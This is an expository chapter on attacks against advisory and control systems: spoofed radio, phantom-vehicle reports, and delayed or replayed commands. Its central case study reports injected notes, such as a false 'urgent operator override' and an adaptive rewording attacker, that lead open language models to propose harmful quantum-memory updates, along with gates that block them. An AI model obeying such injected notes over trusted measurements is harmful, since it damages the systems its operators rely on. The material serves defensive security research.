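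Software that detects fake voices does not yet solve the problem. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard detector on genuine air-traffic recordings and on clones from four open voice systems. The detector flagged 99% of the genuine recordings as fake, but only 75–95% of the clones. The researchers attribute this to the noisy, narrow radio channel, which sounds very different from the studio recordings the detector was trained on.

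A multimodal language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did far better on the same kind of speech, mistaking the clone for the real recording in only 3.8% of comparisons. But its task was much easier than a pilot's, because it was given real and cloned versions of the same words together and was told that one was fake. The clones also lacked the background sounds of a real transmission, such as the beeps around it, which an attacker's radio might add. The study did not test human listeners on air-traffic speech.

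SKYbrary advises pilots to ask for confirmation of a suspicious instruction, because impostors usually do not repeat it when challenged. The question works somewhat like a nonce because a recording cannot answer it, but a person speaking through a live voice clone can. Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore recommend sending signed digital messages with nonces and timestamps alongside the voice channel, and suggest that an aircraft hold its position in the air if the two disagree. Holding is safer than following a false clearance, but it lets anyone with a radio delay traffic, and an electric air taxi can hold only as long as its battery lasts.

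Adoption also lags behind the proposals. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US aircraft communications with FAA ‘incredibly insecure,’ senator says* that the US Government Accountability Office found the Federal Aviation Administration had not completed the risk assessments it needs to address spoofing and jamming.

A language-model advisor reading a transcript of the radio would have less evidence of who is speaking than a pilot would. SKYbrary lists wrong phraseology, instructions that do not fit the situation and an unexpected change of voice among the signs of an impostor. A transcript omits the voice, so an attacker would not need to clone one. Correct phraseology is the kind of stylistic cue that Ye and colleagues found models use to infer the speaker.

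### Fabricated vehicles at a traffic signal

A false identity can also belong to a vehicle that does not exist. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) describes an attack on a simulated traffic signal that relies on radio reports from vehicles instead of road sensors. The signal's controller is a small neural network, not a language model. It learned by trial and error to reduce waiting times, and it reads only numbers.

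The simulation reproduces a four-way intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes, then chooses one of eight combinations of green lights. The attacker controls the reports for only one of the four roads. She can add up to a fixed number of phantom vehicles to each of its two lanes but cannot remove real ones. She sees the traffic on that road and which lights are green, but nothing inside the controller.

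The attacker uses these observations to train a model that imitates the controller and predicts its choice 79% of the time. She then uses the model to find false queue lengths that should change the signal. The researchers compared this method with two cruder ones that need no knowledge of the controller. One adds random numbers of vehicles, and the other always reports the longest queue allowed. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds over eight simulated traffic patterns.

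| Reports from the attacker's road | Up to 10 phantom vehicles per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random additions | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Additions guided by the imitation | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Longest queue allowed, every time | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The simplest consistent lie did at least as much damage as the trained attack. Full access to the controller's internal weights added little. In a separate comparison with ten phantom vehicles per lane, an attacker with that access raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, against 16.4 for the imitation. Attackers gain little from learning more about the controller because they already know that longer queues attract more green time.

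Other drivers bear nearly all of the delay. With ten phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the average wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attacker's share of green time increased from 46% to 66%. A driver could therefore use the attack for personal convenience, without intending to disrupt traffic.

The size of the effect depends on the controller and on the baseline. Across five more controllers trained in the same way, ten phantom vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the controller in the table is more vulnerable than most. The city would lose much of the learned controller's benefit under attack, but waits at both attack levels were still shorter than the 38.9-second average for an ordinary fixed-time signal at this intersection. The experiment covered a single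 intersection and measured delay, not collisions.

This controller reads no text, so it cannot confuse a tool with a user or defer to a manager. It still fails, because nothing checks that the reported vehicles are on the road. A language model that understood role tags perfectly would have the same problem if it received the same counts. The comparison also suggests that the traffic signal takes less skill to attack. Style and wording strongly affect whether a message misleads a language model, whereas anyone who can submit reports to the signal can do most of the possible damage without any skill.

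Signing the reports would stop outsiders, but not an attacker with a stolen credential. One credential is enough if the system accepts a single summary per road. If it counts individual vehicles, the attacker needs a separate false identity for each phantom vehicle, which is harder when each real vehicle has only one valid key. Saleh and colleagues also suggest rejecting queues that grow faster than traffic can arrive, but they have not tested this defense. An attacker who knew the limit could add phantom vehicles slowly enough to stay below it.

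## A case in full: advice on quantum error correction

Unlike the traffic signal, Özgüler's simulated quantum memory has a gate, which accepts a proposal only if measurements of the memory support it, whatever the advisor recommends. The simulation also tracks the physical effect of each false note.

### How a quantum memory corrects errors

A quantum memory stores information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Stray fields and imperfect controls constantly disturb the qubits, and reading a qubit to check for errors destroys the quantum information in it. Error correction therefore spreads the information over many qubits and measures only how they compare with one another.

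An ordinary three-bit code works on the same principle. It stores a 0 as 000 and a 1 as 111, and the computer checks whether the first two bits agree and whether the last two agree. If only the first check fails, the first bit has probably flipped, and the computer flips it back. Neither check reveals whether the stored value is 0 or 1. In a quantum memory, the check results from one round are the syndrome, and the syndromes from all rounds form the passive record. The memory produces this record during normal operation, without extra tests.

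Özgüler's main simulation uses a toric code, which encodes two protected qubits in 18 physical qubits on a grid whose opposite edges join up. Each round has eight independent checks and therefore 256 possible syndromes. The incumbent action after each round is the standard recovery, which flips the smallest set of qubits that would explain the syndrome.

### An error whose direction leaves no trace

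The noise in the simulation turns every qubit through the same small angle $\theta$ in every round, and the sign of $\theta$ gives the direction of the turn. Errors of this kind come from miscalibrated equipment. *Identifying the Sign of Coherent Over-Rotations with Logarithmically Many Pauli Settings* (2026) describes the typical case, an operation that turns the qubit too far by the same amount and in the same direction on every run.

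For a single qubit, a check finds a flip with probability $\sin^2(\theta/2)$. At 0.10 radians, or about 6 degrees, that is about 1 in 400. Because of the square, the probability is the same for $-\theta$. With 18 qubits, several combinations of flips can lead to the same syndrome, and in quantum mechanics such alternatives interfere, so the sign could in principle show up in the interference. Özgüler proves that it does not. Every interference term that survives contains an even number of factors of $\sin\theta$, so the minus signs cancel in pairs. For any number of rounds $R$ and any sequence of syndromes $s_1, \dots, s_R$,

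$$P_{+\theta}(s_1,\dots,s_R) = P_{-\theta}(s_1,\dots,s_R)$$

The proof requires a grid of odd width, error-free checks and the same rotation on every qubit. Under those conditions, even a more capable advisor with a longer record could not recover the sign, because both signs produce the same data with the same probabilities. Özgüler credits *Estimation of coherent error sources from stabilizer measurements* (Orsucci, Tiersch and Briegel, 2015) with an earlier version of this ambiguity, which concerned the outcomes of individual checks rather than the whole record.

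The stored information does depend on the sign of $\theta$. The standard recovery leaves a tiny rotation of the protected qubits, which builds up from round to round in a direction set by that sign. A correction table can undo this rotation by listing, for each syndrome, how far to rotate the protected qubits back. The advisor can propose a table designed for +0.10 radians, one designed for −0.10 radians, or no change.

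Infidelity measures how far the stored state has moved from the original, with 0 for a perfect memory. If the true angle is +0.10, the incumbent recovery leaves an infidelity of about 0.132 after 300 rounds. The +0.10 table cuts it to about 0.0007, while the −0.10 table raises it to about 0.414. A correction with the wrong sign adds the error a second time, as *Identifying the Sign of Coherent Over-Rotations* notes for the simpler case of one operation.

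Choosing at random between the two tables would give an average infidelity of about 0.207, well above the incumbent's 0.132. So without information about the sign, the advisor has no good reason to propose either table, and a confidently worded note from outside can easily sway its choice.

### A measurement that reveals the sign

An extra calibration supplies the missing information. The system prepares a fresh memory in a known state, runs it through 100 rounds of the same noise, and then measures the protected qubits directly. The measurement destroys the state, but nothing of value is stored in it. The measurement detects the accumulated rotation itself, so its result depends on the rotation's sign.

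The measurement has two outcomes, plus and minus. Plus comes up 64.7% of the time at +0.10 radians and 35.3% of the time at −0.10. The main test repeats the calibration on 8,192 memories, which gives about 5,300 plus results at +0.10 and 2,900 at −0.10. The sampling error is about ±1.4 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the two signs are easy to tell apart. Most of the 8,192 repetitions are there to estimate the size of the angle precisely, which the gate also needs.

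*Probing Coherent Noise with Stabilizer Codes* (Huang, 2026) similarly uses known reference states to separate errors that are mirror images of each other. In both cases, the solution is a new experiment rather than a better analysis of the old data.

### What the gate computes

Once the record and the proposed action pass the identity checks, the gate converts the number of plus results into a set $C$ of angles compatible with the data at 99% confidence. For a proposed action $u$, it computes the change in infidelity relative to the incumbent $u_0$,

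$$D_u(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta,u) - \mathcal{R}(\theta,u_0)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the infidelity after 300 rounds. A negative value is an improvement. In the example, the correct table has $D_u \approx -0.13$ and the wrong one $D_u \approx +0.28$. The gate accepts the proposal only if the worst case over all compatible angles is still an improvement of at least 0.001:

$$\max_{\theta \in C} D_u(\theta) + \text{allowances} \le -0.001$$

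The allowances cover numerical error and, in the full version of the rule, changes in the noise since the calibration.

This calculation does not use the advisor's reasoning. Suppose the allowances are large enough. Then, if the true angle lies in $C$, every action that passes is an improvement, even one that an attacker chose after seeing all the data. A bad action can therefore pass only if $C$ misses the true angle, which happens with a probability of at most 1% per calibration. Submitting the same bad proposal repeatedly does not help an attacker, because each submission is checked against the same $C$. But each new calibration is another chance for $C$ to miss the true angle, so an operator who wants a fixed overall guarantee has to divide the permitted failure probability among the calibrations.

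Özgüler tested this property on a related version of the gate that has 13 possible actions and a separate probe qubit for calibration. The test covered all 8,193 possible calibration counts and assumed that the advisor always proposed the worst action the gate would accept. Across 5,076 combinations of angle, instrument error and drift, the chance of accepting an update that missed the promised improvement never exceeded 0.38%, below the permitted limit of 1%. This is stronger evidence than any list of attempted attacks because it doesn't depend on an attacker's wording or a particular model, though it still relies on the gate's assumptions about the instruments and the noise.

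### A false override in twelve workloads

To test the whole loop, Özgüler simulated two calibrations at each of six angles, twelve workloads in total. The advisor was Qwen3:8b, an open model from Alibaba with 8.2 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the calibration counts, the gate's own ranking of the three actions, the actions that the evidence currently supported, and an external note, which was all the attacker controlled.

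The attack used a note presented as an urgent operator override, with a request for the lowest-ranked action. Qwen proposed the table with the wrong sign in all twelve workloads. Simulated outcomes, drawn separately from the calibration data, confirmed that all twelve proposals would have made the memory worse. The attack succeeded even though the same prompt contained the correct ranking and the list of supported actions.

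The table compares three versions of the gate. The first, authorization alone, checks the record's identity and whether the action is on the list. The second adds the calibration evidence, and the third also adds the allowance for elapsed time.

| Condition | Authorization alone | With calibration evidence | With evidence and timing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest note: beneficial updates accepted | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
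| False override: harmful updates accepted | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Evidence from the wrong system: updates accepted | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Authorization stopped every request that cited a record from another system, despite the accompanying note that the mismatch was a dashboard error. It did not stop the false override, and perfect signatures would not have either, because that request cited a genuine record from the right system and the action was on the list.

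The evidence checks also rejected some good updates, partly because the gate's calculation was crude. The gate evaluates the risk at 60,001 angles and adds 0.027 to cover the gaps between them. This margin, a fifth of the incumbent's total infidelity at 0.10 radians, is enough to reject an update that would lower infidelity by only 0.02, however many memories the operator measures. A revised calculation bounds the risk across whole ranges of angles, and with it all twelve calibrations support an update, at least if the controller applies it promptly. An operator could therefore recover some of the lost benefit without weakening the guarantee.

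Retained benefit also depends on which updates the gate rejects. In a separate test with 200 simulated noise paths and fresh calibrations, the full gate rejected all 200 wrong recommendations and accepted 190 of 200 honest ones. The accepted updates provided 97.1% of the total available improvement, so the ten honest ones it rejected would have helped less than average.

### The same attack on a surface code

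The toric simulation assumes perfect checks. A second experiment uses surface codes, a related family of error-correcting codes, with random faults in the operations and measurements. Here the advisor instead proposes changes to a decoder's settings, which are the assumptions about likely faults that the decoder uses to interpret the checks. The gate tests the current and proposed settings on the same calibration records and counts how often the decoder gets the stored value wrong with each.

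Qwen again received a note with a false operator override. Although the prompt labelled the note as untrusted, Qwen proposed the worst-ranked change in all 12 cases. Authorization alone let through six clearly harmful updates, which raised the failure rate by 2.40 to 3.35 percentage points. The simulation did not establish harm for the other six. Every version of the gate that used calibration evidence rejected all 12.

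These 12 cases are not fully independent. They come from four simulated workloads, each with three different amounts of calibration data, and all six harmful updates come from two of the workloads. The experiment is best read as a check that the principle carries over to noisier conditions and a different kind of update. It provides little evidence about how often such attacks would cause harm.

In another part of the experiment, the evidence belonged to a different system. The software warned the advisor about this, but the note described the warning as a bug. Qwen requested an update in all 12 cases despite the warning, and the identity check rejected every request.

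### Fixed and adaptive notes against three models

Qwen3:8b is a small model, and one wording of the attack might overstate or understate the problem. Özgüler therefore tested Qwen and two other open models, Google's Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion), on 24 new toric calibrations. One fixed note claimed authority, a second alleged that the measurement labels or the ranking were corrupted, and a third dictated the form of the output.

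An adaptive attacker had three tries per calibration. After each reply, a simple decision procedure reworded the attacker's message according to whether the model had complied, refused or returned something invalid. The attacker could also see the ranking and the gate's response. The table shows how many of the 24 calibrations had at least one harmful proposal.

| Attack | Qwen3, 8B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-OSS, 20B |
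|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimed authority | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted labels | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Dictated format | 24 | 24 | 4 |
| Adaptive, three tries | 24 | 24 | 12 |

For GPT-OSS, the three fixed notes together succeeded on 4 calibrations, and the adaptive attack succeeded on 12 with the same number of tries. A test with only fixed notes would have made the model look three times as resistant. The adaptive attacker could only choose among prepared wordings, so a determined person could probably succeed on more than 12 of the 24 calibrations.

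Gemma's zeros may reflect incompetence more than resistance. A model that returns an invalid command makes no harmful proposal, and Gemma failed to complete a single task in the maintenance tests below. None of the three models is near the current frontier, although Robinson and colleagues found that much stronger models also often follow malicious advice.

In these tests, the advisors failed on anywhere from none to all of the calibrations, but the gate rejected every harmful proposal, so none was activated. This is as expected, because the gate's decisions do not depend on who made a proposal or why.

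### Blocked attacks that still stop useful work

In the attacks so far, a valid calibration already existed and the advisor only had to pick an action. Real maintenance involves more steps. Özgüler set up 18 tasks in which the calibration was missing, out of date or taken from the wrong system. The advisor had four steps to select the right system, request up to two calibrations and propose an update. The table gives the number of tasks that ended in a beneficial update.

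| Controller and interface | Honest note | Misleading note |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, free text | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3, enforced format | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS, free text | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS, enforced format | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS, direct tool calls | 12 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, free text or enforced format | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed program | 12 | 12 |

With free text, the models failed mostly because they left out required fields, requested operations that did not exist, or, in GPT-OSS's case, issued tool calls the software could not read. Özgüler added the enforced format and the direct tool calls after seeing these failures, so the comparison is exploratory. Once the interface worked, Qwen and GPT-OSS each completed 12 tasks under honest notes. The fixed program also completed 12, which suggests that the available evidence in the other six tasks did not support an update.

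Misleading notes then cut Qwen's total from 12 to 0 and GPT-OSS's from 12 to 8, but caused no harmful activations. A gate can only reject proposals, so it cannot request the calibration that the advisor neglected or replace a bad proposal with a good one. An attacker can therefore keep the incumbent in place indefinitely by preventing the advisor from making a sound proposal.

Blocking a correct update can be harmful. In the example at 0.10 radians, the incumbent's infidelity is 0.132, and the correct update would bring it down to 0.0007. An attacker who only blocks the update therefore keeps the memory's infidelity about 0.13 higher than it would otherwise be, which is nearly half of the 0.28 that the wrong table would add if the gate let it through.

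When the gate rejects a proposal, software could fall back on the highest-ranked supported action, since the gate has already computed the ranking. Özgüler did not test this. A fallback would recover the lost updates where a valid calibration exists, but in the maintenance tasks something has to request the calibration first.

### What the simulation takes for granted

All the physical results are simulated, but the language models' replies were real, and Özgüler measured how long they took. The conversion between the models' response times and the speed of the memory is an assumption. In the main experiment, one second of response time corresponds to a million rounds of error correction, during which the incumbent keeps running.

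The guarantee holds only while the attacker cannot access the calibration measurements, the gate with its clock and records, or the mechanism that applies the accepted action. It also requires a correct noise model, and the gate can accept harmful updates when the noise changes faster than the assumed limit.

The toric simulation makes the demanding assumption that turning the protected qubits back adds no error. In a related calculation at 0.05 radians, correcting in every round stops helping if each correction has more than about 8 chances in a million of scrambling the protected qubits completely. The controller can avoid most of this added error by saving the corrections up and applying them once at the end, which has the same effect in this model.

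The exact risk calculation is also hard to scale. It goes through all 262,144 possible patterns of flips on 18 qubits, and each additional qubit doubles that number. To keep its guarantee, a gate for a useful quantum computer would need an approximation with a proven limit on its error.

### A fixed program does at least as well

Özgüler compared the language models with a deterministic controller, a short program that ignores the notes and proposes whatever the gate ranks first. In the twelve-workload test, the controller matched Qwen under honest notes at every version of the gate, with 12, 10 and 8 beneficial updates. Under the false override, the controller got the same totals, while Qwen got none.

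A larger comparison covered 168 workloads that satisfied the gate's assumptions about drift. For each workload, both controllers could request one extra calibration of 8,192 measurements.

| Controller | Gate | Beneficial updates | Harmful updates | Extra calibrations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, 8B | Authorization alone | 142 | 26 | 104 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Full | 159 | 0 | 123 |
| Fixed program | Authorization alone | 162 | 0 | 105 |
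| Fixed program | Full | 162 | 0 | 105 |

Qwen completed more beneficial updates with the full gate, probably because it could try again after a rejection. The deterministic controller still completed three more than Qwen did with the gate, used 18 fewer calibrations, and needed no gate to avoid harm in these workloads. Özgüler concludes that the controller is the simpler choice here.

The gate does the difficult part of the task, which makes this result less surprising. It estimates the angle, computes the risk of each action and ranks the actions, so the advisor has little to do except pick the top one. In the attack tests, the honest note is only an instruction to follow the trusted measurements, so a program that ignores all text loses nothing. A language model's one advantage is that it can use written information, and these experiments contain almost none worth using. They are good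 evidence against using a language model in this role, but weak evidence about roles in which the text carries useful information.

Machine learning can improve quantum control without using text. Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind (2025), in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, trained a numerical controller on the error checks of a real Willow processor and made the stored information 3.5 times as stable against deliberately added drift. Because such a system takes no text input, a false note cannot mislead it. In Özgüler's comparison, small neural networks trained on calibration histories had an average infidelity of 0.088, about the same as a conventional statistical filter (0.089), compared with 0.225 for leaving the incumbent in place.

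The case for using a language model is stronger when the work consists of many varied procedures. *Vibe Calibration* (2026) presents a language-model agent that brings a 112-qubit processor into operation. According to *QuantumNovelty* (2026), which describes a related agent, the *Vibe Calibration* agent calibrated 108 of the qubits on its own in 4.7 hours, four to five times as fast as manual calibration. These figures measure speed, not resistance to false text. The agent chooses among structured procedures, each with a numerical acceptance criterion and steps for undoing a failed attempt, so its work is also checked before it is accepted.

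A fairer test of the advisor in Özgüler's quantum memory would include notes with facts that the calibration record cannot contain. Suppose a technician writes that someone replaced a control cable an hour after the last calibration. The fixed program ignores the note and keeps using the old record. A language model could request a new calibration. This is a safe way to use unverified text, because a false report then wastes some measurement time but cannot by itself change the recovery.

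## Delayed and expired advice

The technician's note about the replaced cable concerns a calibration that is genuine and comes from the right memory but predates the replacement. The calibration would pass every identity check. Whether the controller can still rely on it depends on how much the noise may have changed since the measurement.

### How advice becomes late

Suppose the chemical tank's advisor reads 78 °C and recommends cutting the coolant flow from 60% to 55%. The advice suits a tank at 78 °C, but it can be wrong by the time the flow changes, for several reasons:

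- The model takes 20 seconds to answer, and the tank warms in the meantime.
- An attacker or a congested network holds the finished message back, so it arrives once, unaltered and late.
- Someone replays the message the next day, after the controller has already acted on it.
- A pump loses pressure just after the reading, so even a prompt answer relies on evidence that no longer describes the plant.

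A faster model reduces the delay from slow answers but not from messages held back on the network. Accepting each message only once stops replays, but a delayed message still passes this check because it hasn't been used before. The gate also needs to know how fast the plant can change in order to judge old evidence.

A controller like Du and Chan's keeps each setting until the next answer arrives, so the data behind a setting becomes older than the model's response time. If each call takes 20 seconds and starts when the last one ends, the data is 20 seconds old when the setting takes effect and 40 seconds old when the next setting replaces it.

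### Why a timestamp on the message is not enough

Encryption does not limit how late a message may arrive. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026) studies the channel that carries commands from German grid operators to equipment such as solar inverters and heat pumps in customers' homes. The channel is encrypted with TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic, so an attacker cannot read a command, change it or deliver it twice. But an attacker on the network path may be able to recognize a command from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. The attacker can then hold it back, forge the low-level receipt that the sender's computer expects, and later release the original, which still passes every cryptographic check.

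In some configurations the delay can in theory reach about 48 hours, the longest that a meter gateway may keep one connection open. The researchers count any delay over 15 minutes as a successful attack, because the German electricity market bills and forecasts in 15-minute intervals. They confirmed the weakness on laboratory hardware. They also estimate that delaying commands to several hundred thousand devices at once could shift the grid's frequency far enough to trigger load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers. They projected this from a single device, and an attacker would need to learn how each targeted type of installation behaves.

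A timestamp inside the encrypted message would let the receiver notice the delay. But the measurements behind an advisor's message are older than the message, and the action may continue long after it arrives. A flow setting that stays in force for an hour, for example, has to be safe for the whole hour. Evidence age therefore runs from the start of the first measurement, rather than the sending time, to the end of the action.

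In Özgüler's main simulation, one time unit is a second of the language model's response time. The calibration takes 0.82 units, the model typically takes 0.78 to respond, and the 300 rounds of recovery take 0.0003. If delivery is instant, a timestamp on the message would put the advice's age near zero, although it is actually about 1.6 units.

Counting from the end of the calibration is also too lenient if the noise changes during it. In the surface-code experiment, Özgüler compared that rule with a stricter one that counts from the average start time of the calibration runs. Of 12 updates proposed under honest notes, the lenient rule accepted 6 and the stricter one 4. All 12 would have helped, so in this sample the stricter rule only rejected more helpful updates. But the lenient rule has no guarantee, because it ignores any drift during calibration.

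### The timing rule

The timing rule extends the gate's worst-case test from the moment of calibration to the end of the action. $U_{\text{cal}}$ is the worst-case change in infidelity at calibration (negative for an improvement). Under the drift bound, the angle changes by at most $v$ radians per time unit, so after an age $A$ it is at most $vA$ away from its value at calibration.

The gate also needs a sensitivity $L$, the most that the comparison between the proposal and the incumbent action can change per radian of drift. The worst case at age $A$ is then at most

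$$U(A) = U_{\text{cal}} + L\,v\,A$$

and the gate accepts the proposal only if $U(A) \le -0.001$.

Özgüler first derives $L$ from a general argument. An angle error of $\Delta$ on each of the 18 qubits can change the comparison by at most $2 \times 18 \times \Delta$ in a single round, so 300 rounds give $L = 2 \times 18 \times 300 = 10{,}800$.

The assumed drift rate is one millionth of a radian per time unit. For advice that is 30 units old, the drift term is

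$$10{,}800 \times 0.000001 \times 30 = 0.324$$

At 0.10 radians, the correct update reduces infidelity by about 0.13. The worst case is therefore a change of about $-0.13 + 0.324 = +0.19$, so the gate rejects the update. But the angle can have moved by at most 0.00003 radians in that time, or 0.03% of its value. The general argument is too pessimistic here because it assumes that the errors from all 300 rounds add up at full strength.

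A sharper calculation uses the response of this particular memory, including the error correction in each round, and bounds how quickly that response can vary with the angle. It gives $L = 123.459$. The drift term falls to about 0.004, the worst case is about −0.13, and the gate accepts. (This illustration omits sampling uncertainty, which makes the real $U_{\text{cal}}$ less favourable than −0.13.)

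Solving the rule for the age gives the time at which the approval expires:

$$A_{\max} = \frac{-0.001 - U_{\text{cal}}}{L\,v}$$

In the same example, advice can be about 12 time units old under the general sensitivity and about 1,060 under the sharper one. Both calculations assume the same physical drift, so the extra time comes entirely from the sharper mathematical analysis. Across the twelve calibrations of the main test, the permitted age ranged from 1.5 to 28 units with the general sensitivity and from 134 to 2,463 with the sharper one.

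### Expiry comes long before harm

To test how much good advice the rule rejects, Özgüler delivered the advisor's twelve beneficial proposals 30 time units late. All twelve would still have improved the memory. The gate retained none of them when it used the general sensitivity, but it retained all twelve with the sharper one, even after Özgüler added the time the gate needs for its own calculation. The test included no harmful proposals, so it could not show whether timing checks block harmful advice.

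A slow-drift test shows what they protect against. After each of 24 calibrations, the angle moved steadily towards the opposite sign at the assumed maximum rate, and Özgüler checked the same update at 161 different delays. A gate that used the calibration evidence but ignored its age accepted updates in 16 of the 24 workloads, and all 16 eventually became harmful. The full rule, with the general sensitivity, allowed no harm. (Both gates rejected the other eight updates from the start.)

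The approvals in those 16 workloads expired after 6 to 25 time units, while the first harm appeared between 46,500 and 66,000. At one second per unit, the approvals lasted less than half a minute, although the update stayed beneficial for about 13 hours. When harm first appeared, the angle had shrunk to roughly half its starting value but had not changed sign, so the fixed correction was too strong.

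An approval therefore expires when the gate can no longer prove an improvement, which is a poor predictor of when harm begins. Operators who treat every expired approval as dangerous will discard a lot of good advice, while those who learn to ignore expiry because no harm has followed will eventually be wrong. A sharper sensitivity reduces both problems.

A fixed time limit cannot account for different rates of change, though it would be simpler. In a supporting test with its own time scale, Özgüler simulated 200 noise paths in which the noise could change quickly and reversed its sign within half a time unit. The gate accepted 178 harmful updates without timing checks and none with them. In another 200 paths, the noise could change only slowly and the evidence was two units old. The full gate accepted 168 beneficial updates in these paths, providing 90.8% of the available improvement. No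 single time limit could have handled both cases, because the dangerous evidence was newer than the harmless evidence.

### When the plant changes faster than assumed

The timing rule depends on its drift bound being correct. In another part of the main simulation, the rotation abruptly changed sign after the calibration. At the assumed rate, a change from +0.10 to −0.10 radians would take 200,000 time units, so the gate did not allow for it. Authorization alone let through 12 harmful updates out of 12, the calibration evidence let through 10, and the full rule let through 8. The fixed program had the same totals as the language model.

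The full rule did slightly better here only because it accepts fewer updates overall. Özgüler found that, for the same reason, the sharper sensitivity let through more harmful updates after the sign flip. In a separate set of 24 workloads that broke the drift bound, the full gate let through 16 harmful updates from the language model and 21 from the fixed program. The program probably did worse because it more reliably completes whatever update the old calibration supports.

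The memory's routine error checks gave no warning because they cannot reveal the sign. The simulations assume a drift bound, but evidence for one has to come from another source, such as a long history of measurements on the same equipment. Even a good history provides little evidence about drift after a change such as a replaced cable. Operators can partly guard against such changes by cancelling earlier approvals after any maintenance, restart or alarm. Özgüler's software supports this with a counter that invalidates all outstanding approvals when it changes, but a person or system still has to report the event.

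### Replayed approvals and measurements

To stop replays, Özgüler's software makes each approval single-use and gives it an expiry time. Just before activation, it checks that nobody has used the approval or swapped the evidence or the action, and repeats the risk calculation for the current time. A lock prevents changes while the software copies the approved action. If two identical requests arrive together, only one succeeds. The software passed 13 scripted tests of these steps, including tests with replays and a clock set backwards.

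An attacker can also replay measurements. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, a 2026 paper on control over networks, describes the usual method, in which the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation, then sends them in place of the current ones while feeding damaging commands to the plant. Ordinary fault detectors, which compare each reading with a prediction, can miss this attack in some linear systems because the recorded readings look like normal operation. The attacker needs no model of the plant. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for car steering, provided the recording comes from a steady state.

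One defense is to add a small secret signal to the commands, so that a replayed recording can be detected because it contains an old effect of the signal instead of the current one. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) applies a similar idea to a controller that runs on a remote cloud service. A dishonest service could resend old control signals, which may escape detection because they are real outputs of the controller. The plant would then run without feedback and might become unstable. The method adds hidden test signals at frequencies kept secret from the service. To go undetected, a replay would have to start at exactly the right moment in the hidden pattern, and the paper proves that the probability of an undetected replay is zero in its idealized setting.

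This test would be hard to copy for a language-model advisor because it relies on a conventional controller's predictable response to the hidden signal, and a language model's advice may not respond predictably. It is more practical to tie each of the advisor's answers to a fresh request with a nonce and to check the age of the evidence separately.

### Checking again just before acting

Software agents have the same problem when they check a fact and act on it later. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks for language-model agents and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between two steps. For example, an agent might find a free calendar slot and book it after someone else has taken it.

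Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. An automated monitor caught at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. Merging the check and the action into one tool, so that the model did no reasoning between them, helped more. With all three defenses combined, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the time between check and action fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

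In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten web-browsing agents, and all ten failed on at least one type of change. In one task, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, but the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. Agents that identify buttons by name instead of by screen position often coped with pop-ups and moving layouts, but this did not help when the price changed, because the correct button now bought a ticket above the limit. Similarly, a controller may send a command to the right valve after the reason for moving it has gone.

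Their defense monitors the page while the model chooses an action, then cancels the action and alerts the user if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the exposed period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. In a plant, measurements change constantly, so the same rule would cancel every action. The controller needs a tolerance, such as the range of temperatures over which a new flow setting remains safe. The gate can then take a new reading just before the action and compare it with that range. This works for the tank's thermometer, but the quantum memory can't be checked this way because its calibration takes thousands of runs.

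### What to do when advice expires

The usual response to an expired approval is to keep the incumbent action, as after a rejected proposal or a failed call. But expiry means only that the gate can no longer prove that the proposal is better, which is no evidence that the incumbent is safe.

The controller can also ask for new measurements and new advice, as long as the whole cycle fits within the period of validity. For the weakest of Özgüler's twelve calibrations, the general sensitivity allows an age of 1.53 time units. The calibration and a typical model response already take 1.60, and the gate's own calculation typically adds another 0.88, so repeating the cycle would usually produce another expired answer. Jiang and colleagues describe the same problem on websites, where an agent can indefinitely repeat the cycle of reading a one-time password, submitting it too late and requesting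 another. A controller should therefore limit the number of attempts and then do something else. The operator may be able to avoid the problem with a faster advisor or a less pessimistic bound.

Keeping the current setting is unsafe when the plant is already moving towards a limit. Suppose the tank is at 88 °C and heating up, and a proposal to raise the coolant flow expires on the way to the controller. Holding the flow at 60% would let the tank pass the 90 °C limit. More cooling is the sensible fallback if it is safe for the process. Acting on an expired proposal to cut the flow, however, could cause the harm the limit exists to prevent. Engineers can set a rule in advance that holds the flow while the tank is cool and stable, and switches to full cooling above, say, 86 °C. A local controller with its own thermometer can apply the rule without waiting for the advisor or the network.

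An attacker can trigger whatever fallback the engineers choose by delaying messages until they expire. Stoll and colleagues point out that a delayed message the receiver no longer accepts has the same effect as one that never arrives. An expiry check therefore turns a delay attack into a denial of service. For the tank, this mostly reduces production, but it is dangerous when the missing message is the emergency command.

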